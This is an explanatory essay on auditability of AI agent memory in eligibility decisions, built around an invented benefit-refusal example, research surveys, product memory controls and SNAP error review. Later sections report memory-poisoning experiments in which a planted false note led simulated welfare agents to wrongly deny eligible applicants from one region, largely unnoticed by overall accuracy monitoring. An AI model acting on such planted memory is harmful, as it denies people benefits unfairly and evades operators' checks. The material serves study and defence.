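# Risks of unauditable agent memory in eligibility, identity, medical and financial decisions

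## How an agent stores facts about a person and uses them later

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that completes tasks by taking steps and using tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a calendar or an agency's case database. The language model takes in text and produces more text. It retains nothing after an exchange because its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change with use.

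Agent memory is information that an agent keeps after a session ends and can use in a later one. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes the typical memory as a discrete inference about the user, which the agent stores in ordinary language and reads back as context for later requests. The agent is therefore often storing its own interpretation of what the person typed.

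*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts two designs. In the older one, the agent receives a task, completes it and resets, so a designer can judge its safety one session at a time. In the newer one, preferences, open tasks, permissions and past mistakes carry over, and any of them can shape the agent's next step. A customer-support agent that carries one case across many sessions and several human operators fits the newer design, even if it doesn't run around the clock. People don't have to explain their circumstances twice, but an error can also persist after the session that produced it.

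In an invented example, a benefit programme has an income limit of $2,500 a month. Before April, an applicant tells the agency's agent that the household earns $3,400 a month, and the agent stores the figure. On 1 April the household's income falls to $1,900. The agency updates its database on 22 April, but the agent's memory still holds $3,400, so on 5 May the agent refuses the claim even though the household is under the limit. The old figure is a stale fact, which was true when the agent stored it but no longer is. If the agent had stored a neighbour's income for this household instead, that would be a wrong fact, which was never true of the person.

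### The memory cycle

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces memory to three operations called formation, evolution and retrieval. An observation before them and an action after them complete a five-step cycle.

The agent first observes something, such as a message, an uploaded payslip or the result of a database query. It then writes part of what it observed to memory. The crudest method appends everything. According to Ding and colleagues, production systems more often condense the conversation into short facts and merge these with what they already hold. A long exchange may then be reduced to "Household income is $3,400 a month", even if the applicant also mentioned that the overtime would stop in spring.

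The next step is consolidation, in which the agent condenses many past exchanges into a few stored statements. It merges duplicates, settles conflicts between entries and drops what looks useless. Ding and colleagues cite a measurement from a deployment of 15,000 messages, in which memory grew by about three tokens per message (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough to hold only a small fraction of what people wrote. Some systems summarise the exchanges and then summarise the summaries. Others link short notes to one another or build a graph of dated facts. A summary in the benefit case might read "income above programme limit, prefers letters to email". The statement about income is a derived fact, meaning that the agent inferred it from other stored statements, and the summary no longer includes the income figure.

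In a later session, the system builds a query from the current task and retrieves the entries that seem relevant. Hu and colleagues write this as *m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*), where *M* is the whole memory, *o* the current observation, *Q* the task and *m* the part that retrieval returns. The agent's action is then *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where π is its policy, which maps these inputs to an action. Because the policy receives only the retrieved part of memory, a correct entry that retrieval misses has no effect on the decision, while an outdated entry that it returns has its full effect. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, so they don't use a correction that arrives halfway through.

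Finally, the agent refuses the claim, drafts the letter and closes the case. It may also record the outcome in memory as a new entry, "Claim refused, over income", dated May. The next session may then find two entries that appear to support each other, although both come from the same outdated income figure.

Researchers have studied these steps unevenly. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 87 deal with any check on an entry before the agent relies on it, and 66 with forgetting. These counts reflect researchers' interests, and products may be better or worse than the literature suggests. Still, commercial systems are unlikely to be strong in just the areas that researchers have studied least.

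### Where memory sits

An agent can store memory outside the model, in files and databases, or inside it, in the weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, rates external memory as usually interpretable and updateable, though this depends heavily on how well the memory is built and how well retrieval works. These conditions matter because external stores differ a lot.

Conversation history is the simplest form of memory. The system saves the transcript and loads some of it into the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Transcripts are easy to read and edit, though finding the right line in months of sessions takes work. Ding and colleagues point out that text in the window carries no label for its source or authority unless someone adds one, and that models make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. In the benefit case, the transcript should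 preserve the $3,400 figure word for word because the applicant did say it, and deleting the line would falsify the record of the conversation. The problem arises when the agent treats an old remark as a current fact.

Saved text notes are short statements in ordinary language and are the easiest store to read and edit. The old income is stored as a single line that an official could correct in seconds, if the official knew it existed. Ding and colleagues describe the memory sandbox, a 2023 interface that displays an agent's memories as objects a user can inspect, change and delete. Deleting a memory removes the object on the screen but does not remove summaries the agent has already computed from it.

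A vector store cuts text into passages and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The system converts a query the same way and returns the nearest passages. A person can read the passages but not the numbers, and can replace or delete a passage fairly easily. Ding and colleagues observe that an embedding doesn't record when a passage expired or what superseded it. A passage with $3,400 and a passage with $1,900 can therefore both lie very close to the query "household income".

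Knowledge graphs store facts as links between things, such as a link between a household and its monthly income of $3,400. Someone with a little training can read and edit them link by link. The better designs also attach dates. Engram, one system in the survey, records both when a fact was true and when the system received it, and it marks old facts as invalid instead of deleting them. In such a graph, the $3,400 link should end on 31 March, but if the system never receives the new information, the link stays open and looks current.

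Model weights are the hardest form of memory to audit, because nobody can read a particular fact from them or delete it like a row in a table. Some research systems write new information into small add-on modules, which protects the main weights from a bad update but leaves no record of where the change came from. An agency has little reason to put one applicant's income into a model's weights deliberately, but it could do so accidentally by training on old case files.

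Real systems mix these stores, which makes the benefit case hard to repair. On 22 April the agency changes one database row. By then the old income may also exist in a transcript, a note, a passage with its embedding, a graph link and a cached prompt (prepared text that a system reuses to save computing). A search for "3,400" would find most of these copies but miss the summary that reads "income above programme limit", which is enough to refuse the claim.

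### Memory and the system of record

A system of record is the database that an organisation has chosen to treat as authoritative for a fact, such as a payroll file or a patient chart. Somebody is responsible for it, each fact has a set place in it, and staff know where to send a correction. Agent memory accumulates as a by-product of conversations. Usually nobody has decided that it is authoritative for anything, but it gains authority in practice when an agent acts on it.

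Ding and colleagues model a well-governed memory entry as a record with eight fields: the stored value, what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for what, whether and how it may change, its provenance (where it came from and how it was transformed), a link to the decisions it affected, what type of thing it is, and a timestamp. They write that most memory systems explicitly represent only the value. Memory needs something like the other seven fields to be auditable, meaning that people can inspect it, trace it to a source, reconstruct what it contained at the time of a past decision, and make corrections that take effect.

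The official database can also be wrong. From 1 April to 22 April its record was out of date, and a refusal on 10 April would have been due to that error. If the applicant had told the agent about the lost income on 3 April, the agent's memory would have been more accurate than the database for nineteen days. By 5 May, the database had held the correct figure for thirteen days and the agent's memory was out of date. The refusal letter is the same whether the agent never queried the database, queried it but gave the remembered figure more weight, or reused the saved result of a query from before 22 April.

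Agent memory also differs from document retrieval, though the two share much of their machinery. According to Hu and colleagues, document retrieval draws on a largely static body of knowledge, while agent memory persists and changes with the agent's own experience. A chatbot that looks up the $2,500 limit in published guidance is using document retrieval, which requires no stored facts about the household.

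### Who runs such agents in late 2026

Most of the government assistants confirmed to have launched are on the document side of that line. Britain's Government Digital Service added GOV.UK Chat to its mobile app in May 2026. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. The service runs on Anthropic's Claude models and is designed to answer only within the scope of government guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

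The US federal chatbot at America.gov opened on 29 September 2026. Its privacy policy rules out keeping a person's messages or search history, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. The article also reports that the government wants the site to handle Medicare enrolment and passport applications next year. Those tasks depend entirely on personal data, and the site does not explain how it would do them under that policy. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November that logged-in use and the ability to act for users would come later, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

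Agents that remember people, or do something close to it, are at the pilot stage. The closest match is a planned British assistant for job seekers. Anthropic, which is building it with the government, promises that it will keep context between visits and let users control what it remembers. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that using the assistant would be optional and that it expected a pilot later that year. In October, the Department for Work and Pensions named an AI assistant, Work Hub, in *Free careers support now available through Jobcentres* as part of a service still in development. It is unclear whether Work Hub is the same product.

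The US tax authority is piloting an AI agent for suspected fraud cases. An official quoted in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud* wants it to read taxpayers' replies, summarise them and build a case for an employee to decide. He gave no date for deployment and did not describe the tool as having memory. But a summary that an agent writes and an official relies on later serves much the same purpose as memory, and can go wrong in much the same way.

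South Korea's AI Government24 pilot handled 30 million conversations between March and June 2026, according to *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026), a blog post by the technology vendor Cognizant. The same post counts 28.48 million cumulative users, or roughly one conversation each, and most people typed the name of a procedure, which leaves little for an agent to remember and use later. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan agent pilots and fewer than a third have oversight frameworks in place, but planning a pilot commits an agency to very little. As described by their operators and builders, none of the services above grants or refuses a claim based on remembered facts, so the benefit case remains hypothetical for these services.

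It is unclear whether particular hospitals or lenders already run agents that remember patients or customers. Gleason said that staff at the federal health department and its Medicare agency compare and analyse documents with browser-based models but lack agents. That account covers government staff, so it is weak evidence about hospitals. Hu and colleagues list financial investigation among the fields that need agents with managed memory, but a need for such agents does not show that lenders use them. Some banks have set limits on their own agents, as the section on financial decisions discusses.

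Consumer assistants have gone further, at least as products. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* points to OpenAI's consumer agent and to Anthropic's directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as calendars, email and file storage. It also describes an agent that took an hour to order cupcakes. Gleason had a better experience when she used an AI agent after months of trying to recover wrongly withheld local taxes. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, asked her for it, uploaded it and followed up by phone. She had not yet confirmed that the refund would arrive.

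In her case, the agent worked for the applicant, not the agency. An agency could therefore keep its own database current, give its own software no memory, and still receive a form listing the $3,400. New America describes a hypothetical case with the same arrangement, in which a personal agent submits an outdated medical record and its owner loses a benefit as a result.

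## What it takes for memory to be auditable

Suppose the applicant appeals the 5 May refusal. The official handling the appeal needs to read what the agent's memory holds about the household, find out where the $3,400 came from, establish what information the agent was working from on 5 May, and make sure the next claim doesn't fail for the same reason. Memory is auditable when someone can do all four. A system can offer one of these abilities without the others, so each is worth defining separately.

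### Four abilities

Inspection means being able to read everything in memory that could affect a decision about a person. A page that shows the note "Household income is $3,400 a month" but leaves out the summary "income above programme limit" is not enough, because the agent could refuse the claim based on the summary alone.

Tracing means following a stored statement back to its source, through every rewriting in between. The official would trace the summary to the income note, and the note to the applicant's original message. That message also mentioned that the overtime would stop in spring, which matters a good deal to the appeal. A label such as "source: conversation" wouldn't lead the official to that message.

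Reconstruction is the ability to establish what memory contained at the time of a past decision and which part of it the agent retrieved. If someone corrected the recorded income to $1,900 on 20 May, an official who looks in June sees the new figure and can't tell why the agent had refused the claim. A decision snapshot, a saved copy of exactly what the agent had in front of it when it decided, would show which figure it was given. A dated copy of the whole memory would help less, because it would include entries that the agent didn't retrieve and that had no effect on the outcome.

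Correction is the ability to change a fact so that the agent then acts on the new version. This requires correction propagation, which carries the change to every derived fact, copy and decision that relied on the original. Editing the note doesn't guarantee that the agent will now treat the household as under the limit, but resubmitting the claim tests whether it does. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for whether agents defer too much to memory, includes cases in which an outdated memory still affects the answer even though the agent recognises the newer one.

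These abilities are separate, but some of them depend on the same records. Ding and colleagues point out that when a system hasn't recorded provenance, auditors can examine only an entry's present value and have no trail to follow to delete or reverse anything. An agency therefore has to record sources when the agent writes an entry, because it can't reliably recover them after an appeal arrives.

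### Explanations, logs, accuracy and privacy

An audit of memory can show what an agent retrieved, such as an income of $3,400 and a limit of $2,500, but not how the model weighed those figures. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened during an agent's run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. It notes that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. In the appeal, the official could rerun the decision without the $3,400 entry to test its influence, but would still need a payslip to learn whether the household was over the limit. Asking the agent why it refused produces more generated text, which may not match what caused the refusal.

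An ordinary activity log is also not enough. It might record that the agent queried memory at 10:42, received entry 17 and sent a letter. If the agent later overwrote entry 17, the official can tell that the agent retrieved it but not what it contained at the time. A log of the May session also leaves out the earlier conversation that produced the entry. Logs need protection against later changes too, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the works they reviewed. They collected those works by following citations from fifteen starting works and used no independent second coder, so the finding is only suggestive about the wider field.

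Accuracy is independent of auditability. A memory could contain only true facts and have no sources for any of them. A memory that holds the outdated $3,400 with a full history is wrong, but an official can find and correct the error.

Privacy overlaps with auditability, since both give people reasons to see and delete what an organisation holds about them. But they also conflict, because protecting privacy usually means keeping less data, while reconstructing a decision requires the old values. If the applicant asks the agency to erase the $3,400 in June, the agency may destroy the evidence that would win the appeal. Ding and colleagues identify the same conflict in provenance ledgers that nobody can alter, which protects the records against tampering but makes deletion requests hard to honour. They found no work that reconciles tamper protection with deletion.

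### Hard cases

An agent might keep one readable page about each applicant, with no sources. An official could inspect the page but couldn't trace anything on it. A correction might not last, because the agent may rebuild the page from old conversations and restore the error. Whether the official could reconstruct what the page said on an earlier date depends on whether the system keeps dated copies. The page would probably still do well in a demonstration, because readability is the only one of its qualities that a visitor can check quickly.

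A complete log that nobody can amend supports inspection, tracing and reconstruction, but not correction. A transcript should preserve what the applicant said, so the system needs a way to add a later entry that supersedes the old one, and retrieval that uses the later entry. Without both, the agent will keep acting on known errors.

A settings page that lists saved memories but omits inferred ones doesn't let users inspect everything, and may mislead them more than having no page at all. An applicant who deletes their saved income and then sees an empty list can reasonably think that information about their income is no longer used, even though the inference "income above programme limit" remains in use.

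Nobody can read a model's weights fact by fact, so knowledge trained into them lacks all four abilities. An operator who archived the model used on 5 May could run it again to reproduce its behaviour, but that would not reveal the fact behind it. Retraining on corrected files might change later answers, but the operator would have to test the model to find out.

The last case is a store that the operator can read and the affected person cannot. The operator has every ability and the applicant has none, so the definition has to specify who does the auditing. Operator access alone is too weak a standard for decisions about people, because an official may have no reason to doubt a dated, well-sourced entry. Between 1 April and 22 April, checking the agency's own database would have confirmed the wrong figure, while the applicant knew that the income had fallen. An agency may have grounds to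 withhold some entries, for instance during a fraud investigation, but the person (or someone acting for them) must at least be able to see the facts behind a decision and start a correction.

### The *Always-On Agents* framework

Ding and colleagues assess each memory entry on six axes: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability (whether people can reverse the entry's effects) and actionability (whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment). These axes correspond to the fields of their model record other than the value and the timestamp. An entry with more influence over actions should meet stricter requirements on the other axes, so "income above programme limit" needs better provenance than "prefers letters to email".

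They then propose five invariants, which are properties that every change to memory should preserve:

- Authority monotonicity: an entry may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force. If the applicant allowed the agency to use a payslip until 30 April, the agent can't rely on it on 5 May.
- Scope non-expansion: no change may silently widen an entry's permitted use. The agent can't carry one household's income into a relative's claim.
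- Deletion propagation: deleting an entry must also reach its summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and other derived copies.
- Provenance preservation: condensing an entry must leave enough of its history for people to verify, attribute and revise the result.
- Rollback traceability: every action must keep a link to the entries that justified it. When the agency discovers a bad entry, it can then list the decisions it has to reopen.

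Provenance preservation makes memory traceable. Rollback traceability provides much of what reconstruction needs and, together with deletion propagation, much of what correction needs. The invariants on authority and scope govern what an agent may do with memory, not whether the memory can be audited, although an audit could expose a breach of either. None of the five requires that anyone, including the person described, be able to read the store, so a system could satisfy them all and still deny an applicant the first step, which is reading the record.

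Researchers seem to have given these properties modest attention. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded in their survey, 88 touch on auditing, 66 on forgetting and only 27 on any form of rollback, which means reversing the effects of a bad entry. None reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires.

Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines three operations. Some systems restore an earlier version of a stored fact, some compensate for a task that stopped halfway, and some undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The refused household needs the agency to undo an outside effect, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest of the three.

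They call their collection a scoped map, not a census. In a blind check of 236 works, the coders' pooled agreement was 0.82 on the stages of the memory cycle and 0.74 on the axes, which is respectable for labels that overlap this much. A label records only that a work touches on a stage, so 88 works on auditing does not mean 88 auditable systems. Search rounds that leaned towards governance topics enlarged the collection more than fourfold but raised the governance share only from about a sixth to about a third, so the gap is hard to blame on a careless search. Work that uses other vocabulary could still change this result.

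The gap may also be closing. The share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% to 46% between 2023 and 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the year and relies on preprints. Some of the neglect is reasonable, because trivial memories such as a font preference don't need a rollback procedure. Ding and colleagues accept that their prescriptions don't apply to short-lived, inconsequential memory.

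### Formal conditions for correct memory

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, give a mathematical account of what correct memory requires. They write the memory at time *t* as *M*ₜ = (*D*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *P*ₜ), where *D*ₜ is the stored content, *S*ₜ the links within it and *P*ₜ the policies that govern access and change. Each unit of content has a history

*V* = ⟨(*v*₁, *t*₁, π₁), …, (*v*ₖ, *t*ₖ, πₖ)⟩,

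in which every entry combines a value *v*, a timestamp *t* and a provenance π. The household's income would have two entries, $3,400 from the applicant's message and $1,900 from the agency's database on 22 April. Memory is correct if it meets six conditions:

1. Query soundness: a query returns the most recent value as current, and returns earlier values only on request.
2. Transition soundness: every change obeys the policies, and no revision leads memory to return a superseded value as current.
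3. Dependency consistency: a change to one unit triggers a fresh evaluation of the units that depend on it.
4. Provenance preservation: revising or forgetting a unit keeps its chain of sources for as long as the unit remains reachable.
5. Bounded active state: the active part of memory stays within a set size, and archived content remains recoverable.
6. Retrieval-induced adaptation: each retrieval updates a unit's salience, a score that protects frequently used content from being archived.

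On this account, the correctness of memory depends on the whole sequence of its states and can't be judged from one record. In the benefit case, for example, the income note on 5 May is a faithful copy of what the applicant said, and the summary follows from the note. The failure is that neither was updated to reflect the change of 22 April. Orogat and Mansour add that existing benchmarks mostly test whether answers are right, so a system that overwrites its history can still score well if its recent answers are correct.

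Under the third condition, a change should travel only along links where one fact can entail a change in another, such as the link from income to eligibility, and not between facts that are merely related, such as income and a preference for letters. According to Orogat and Mansour, current systems don't do this. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from conversations, overwrites or deletes a fact when a new one conflicts with it, which removes the evidence needed for reconstruction. Zep, which stores dated facts in a graph, keeps the old link and marks it invalid, but it does this one link at a time, so it could invalidate the $3,400 link and leave "income above programme limit" unchanged.

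Meeting the six conditions doesn't make memory auditable because, like the five invariants, they include no right of inspection. The sixth also complicates an audit. An official who reads memory through an ordinary query changes the salience scores, and reconstructing the decision of 5 May would require both the values and the scores from that day.

The first condition has a more serious limit, because the most recent value may not be the true one. Suppose the applicant uploads an old payslip on 2 May and the agent records $3,400 under that date. A memory that meets all six conditions could then return $3,400 as the current income. To prevent this, the memory must record each fact's validity interval, the period during which the fact is held to be true, separately from the date the system received it. Orogat and Mansour do want a future database engine to store both.

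Their evidence so far is mostly conceptual. They argue that no system built on ordinary record-by-record operations can meet the conditions, but describe the supporting observations as "structural claims, not theorems". Their prototype, MemState, shows that an existing graph database can support the kind of memory they propose. They plan to test it against Mem0 and Zep over 500 turns but have not yet done so. They acknowledge that their design makes erasure harder than in an ordinary database, because a deleted record can leave traces in other records' provenance and salience.

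### What current products let users see and change

The makers of four widely used assistants describe their memory controls in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and Microsoft's help pages for Copilot. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the controls vary by plan and region.

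| Product | What the user can see and change | What a single step leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | A summary the user can correct and, on some accounts, a list of saved memories to edit or delete | Deleting a chat leaves any separate saved memory made from it; deleting the memory leaves the chat |
| Anthropic's Claude | A list of topics, each of which the user can read, edit or delete | Deleting a chat leaves the memories made from it |
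| Google's Gemini | Saved information the user can view, edit or delete | Disconnecting an app leaves its information in past chats; deleting the chats leaves it in the app |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Saved memories the user can delete one by one or all at once | Deleting a chat, or switching memory off, leaves the saved memories |

Claude has the strongest documented form of inspection, since Anthropic promises that the list of topics includes everything Claude remembers. On paid plans, however, Claude can also search past chats, so it could retrieve a figure from an old conversation even if the list omits it. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that the product doesn't display individually. Microsoft distinguishes the memories that Copilot saves from the inferences it makes from earlier conversations.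 ChatGPT and Copilot both come close to the case of a settings page that shows only part of what the assistant uses.

The other three companies offer some help with tracing. ChatGPT can display sources under a response, though OpenAI warns that they may not show every factor that shaped it. Claude links to the original chats when it refers to them. Gemini labels responses that used saved information, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong. For connected apps, Google says only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used.

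Reconstruction gets the least support. OpenAI lists version history as a control for saved memories on some plans. This could show how an entry changed, but not everything the assistant retrieved for a given answer. Anthropic doesn't log memory edits by individual members of an organisation, but its exports include memory entries, so an organisation could recover an earlier state if it had run an export at the right time.

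A fact is easiest to correct when it is stored in one place. According to Anthropic, a change to one of Claude's memory topics applies to every later conversation. Removing a fact from ChatGPT can require deleting the saved memory, the original chat and any files that contain it, then disconnecting the relevant apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. Google tells users to delete the chats and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could find the information again if either remained. Anthropic's older design, still available on Enterprise plans, removed deleted conversations from its memory summary. The newer design gives users finer control over each topic, but it keeps memories from deleted conversations until the user deletes those memories too.

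These controls weren't designed for benefit claims or medical decisions, and two of the companies restrict memory in such settings. OpenAI turns off its newer form of memory by default in healthcare and regulated workspaces, and tells users not to enter protected health information when using it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with public-sector agreements or agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The assistant Anthropic is helping to build for British job seekers would presumably need a different arrangement.

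The memory controls also belong to the account holder, who may not be the person the memory describes. Anthropic lists the people in a user's work and life among the things Claude remembers. If a caseworker's assistant remembered an applicant's income, the caseworker could correct it on the settings page, but the applicant could neither see nor correct it.

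## The argument that unauditable memory is a liability, and the objections

The case against letting an agent decide claims from unauditable memory has five premises:

1. The agent's decision depends on facts stored in its memory.
2. Some of those facts are stale or wrong.
3. Neither the operator nor the person concerned can find the error without inspecting the memory.
4. An adverse decision (a refusal, a cut, an accusation or worse terms) does serious harm and is slow to undo.
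5. Whoever makes the decision owes the person accuracy and reasons.

If all five are true, the organisation will harm some people through errors it can't find, and give them reasons it can't check. Unauditable memory is then a liability, meaning a foreseeable source of harm that the organisation has to answer for, whether or not a court would award damages. The argument doesn't assume that agents make more mistakes than caseworkers. It is weak for an agent that remembers only that someone prefers letters to email.

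### Stored errors and the harm they do

Agents tend to repeat what is in their memory. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports tests that placed a false claim in the session memory of agents built on several frameworks, which are software kits for assembling agents. The agents repeated the claim in 66.9% of responses with OpenClaw and 92.8% with AutoGen, and never in control runs where the claim was absent. OpenClaw also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary tasks, so its lower repetition rate may partly reflect general weakness. Repeating a false claim is different from refusing someone a benefit because of it, but the results suggest that these agents rarely question what they remember.

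Small error rates add up when a decision relies on several facts. Suppose an agent uses five stored facts, each correct with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent. All five are correct with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, so 9.6% of decisions rest on at least one error. With ten facts, the share is 18.3%. The 98% is an assumption (the next section covers measured staleness), and the result also depends on independence. If all five facts came from one interview and always went out of date together, only 2% of decisions would rest on an error.

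Many of these errors would be harmless. A household whose income is recorded as $1,850 instead of $1,900 is still under the $2,500 limit. But when a programme requires applicants to meet every condition, the errors that do matter mostly affect eligible people. Suppose each error reverses whether the applicant appears to meet a condition. An eligible applicant is then refused if any of the five facts is wrong, which has a 9.6% chance. An applicant who fails exactly one condition gets the benefit only if that fact is wrong and the other four are right, which has a 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 1.8% chance.

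*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) notes that errors in SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, can deprive people of basic subsistence. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes an applicant who learns only one of three reasons for a refusal, fixes that problem, reapplies and is refused again, losing time and benefits on each attempt. The household in the benefit case could also be refused again if the agency corrected the income note but not the summary derived from it.

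A disputed refusal of benefits can go unresolved for weeks. According to WPTV's *Palm Beach County mom loses Medicaid and food assistance as benefit denials*, Florida told a mother who had left her job that she was making too much money. Her six-year-old son stopped going to therapy. About four weeks after her interview with the station, she was still trying to get answers from the state. People in her position have a right to appeal, but she says nobody offered her an appeal. The story doesn't mention an AI agent or establish that the state was wrong.

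The duty to give reasons also requires more than stating a reason in a letter. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes explaining a refusal from letting people contest it, which requires evidence they can test. "Your income is over the limit" explains the refusal of 5 May, but the applicant can't tell what to dispute without the income figure and its date.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says this gap almost certainly reflects selection effects and doesn't claim that access caused the wins. The coding probably widened the gap too. A single researcher coded every case and, when access was borderline, recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims. This made strong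 cases more likely to be counted as having access.

### Whether checking outcomes is enough

The premise easiest to dispute is that nobody can find the error without inspecting memory. An operator could take a sample of the agent's refusals, establish each household's real circumstances and count the mistakes. This would work whatever the memory contained, and it would also catch mistakes unrelated to memory.

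US states already do something like this for SNAP. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, a reviewer samples refusals, suspensions and terminations and checks the stated reason against documents in the household's case record. If the documents don't verify the reason, the reviewer may contact the household or someone who knows it. A refusal that the reviewer still can't verify counts as invalid. In fiscal year 2023, 17% of these decisions were inaccurate, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

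The same check would catch the mistake of 5 May, because by then the agency's database held the correct income of $1,900. The premise as stated is therefore too strong, but outcome checks still have gaps. A sample gives the agency an error rate and a list of mistakes among the sampled households, while wrongly refused households outside the sample stay refused. The check also doesn't show which memory entry caused a mistake, so the same household's next claim could fail for the same reason. Finally, the reviewer needs a record independent of the agent. If the agent had copied "income above programme limit" into the case file, the reviewer might rely on that error to confirm the refusal.

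Outcome checks also depend on what the authorities choose to count. SNAP reviewers don't count a wrongful refusal if the state properly checked the federal immigration-status database and got a wrong answer. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the resulting refusal counts as correct. CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty group, notes that the federal government doesn't calculate how much money wrongly refused households should have received.

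From 2027, states with high SNAP payment error rates must cover part of the cost of benefits, but that rate counts only payments of the wrong amount, not wrongful refusals. FRAC notes that a state that refused everyone would have an error rate of zero. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes such systems as untested. Neither article describes them as agents with memory, but a state could add an agent that wrongly refused people without raising its payment error rate.

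A weaker premise withstands these objections. An operator that does not inspect its agent's memory can estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it will miss most of the individual errors and often their cause. The affected person may know that the refusal is wrong but not which memory entry to challenge. The weaker premise is enough for the argument because the organisation owes accuracy to every applicant, not only to those in the sample.

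### A simulated benefits agent

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one false memory entry can do. The researchers first audited three frameworks, LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK, against six safety principles. None of the three enforced any of the principles by default or had a built-in check on what enters long-term memory. The researchers then used LangChain to build an agent that approved or denied welfare claims.

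The researchers generated 250 artificial claims, 50 from each of five regions. Under the simple rule, the correct decision was to approve anyone with an income below $40,000 and a household of more than two people. Each run covered 40 claims. At the eleventh claim, the researchers added one false note to the agent's memory. The note looked like official policy and disadvantaged applicants from one region.

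The main test used Qwen-2.5 3B, a small model, in three runs with different random seeds. Without the note, its accuracy averaged 0.908, although one run scored only 0.750. With the note, average accuracy fell to 0.558 and the agent wrongly denied 88.9% of eligible applicants from the targeted region. It denied all those it processed after the note, so it had presumably processed the other 11.1% earlier.

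Larger models were no better at resisting the note. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o were each tested in one run of 40 claims. After the note, both also denied every targeted applicant, and their accuracy fell from perfect to 0.875, or five errors each. The small model lost more accuracy because it made more mistakes on claims that the note didn't target.

The researchers then made the rule more realistic by requiring an income below $38,000, a household of at least three, a dependant under 18, no benefits in the previous 12 months and at least 24 months' residence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini each decided 80 claims per condition, with one random seed. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

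| | Sonnet 4.6, no note | Sonnet 4.6, false note | GPT-4o-mini, no note | GPT-4o-mini, false note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| Errors in 80 claims | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Wrongful denial rate, targeted group | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Wrongful denials, targeted group of eight | 0 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| All other errors | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Hossain and colleagues don't state the size of the targeted group, but only eight fits GPT-4o-mini's results. A rate of 0.875 requires a multiple of eight, and a group of sixteen would mean fourteen wrongful denials, when the model made only eight errors in total. The paper's headline 3.5-fold rise in wrongful denials is therefore an increase from two people to seven, in one model. Sonnet's wrongful denials started at zero, so it has no such ratio.

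The paper calls this damage difficult to detect, and the conference abstract of *The Containment Gap* makes the stronger claim that it is "invisible to standard monitoring". "Difficult to detect" is fair for GPT-4o-mini if the operator monitors only overall accuracy. The model made just two more errors in 80 claims, partly because it made three fewer outside the targeted group, and so small a change looks like chance. The description is less convincing for Sonnet, which went from no errors to six. Qwen's accuracy fell by 35 points under the simple rule, and an operator who measured accuracy would hardly miss that.

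"Invisible" is an overstatement for both models under the five-factor rule. An operator that compared wrongful denials by region would see the rate rise from 0.25 to 0.875 for one model and from 0 to 0.75 for the other. But to make that comparison, it would need to know which applicants were eligible, and a real agency learns that only by reviewing cases. Anyone who read the agent's memory could have found the note without reviewing any claims.

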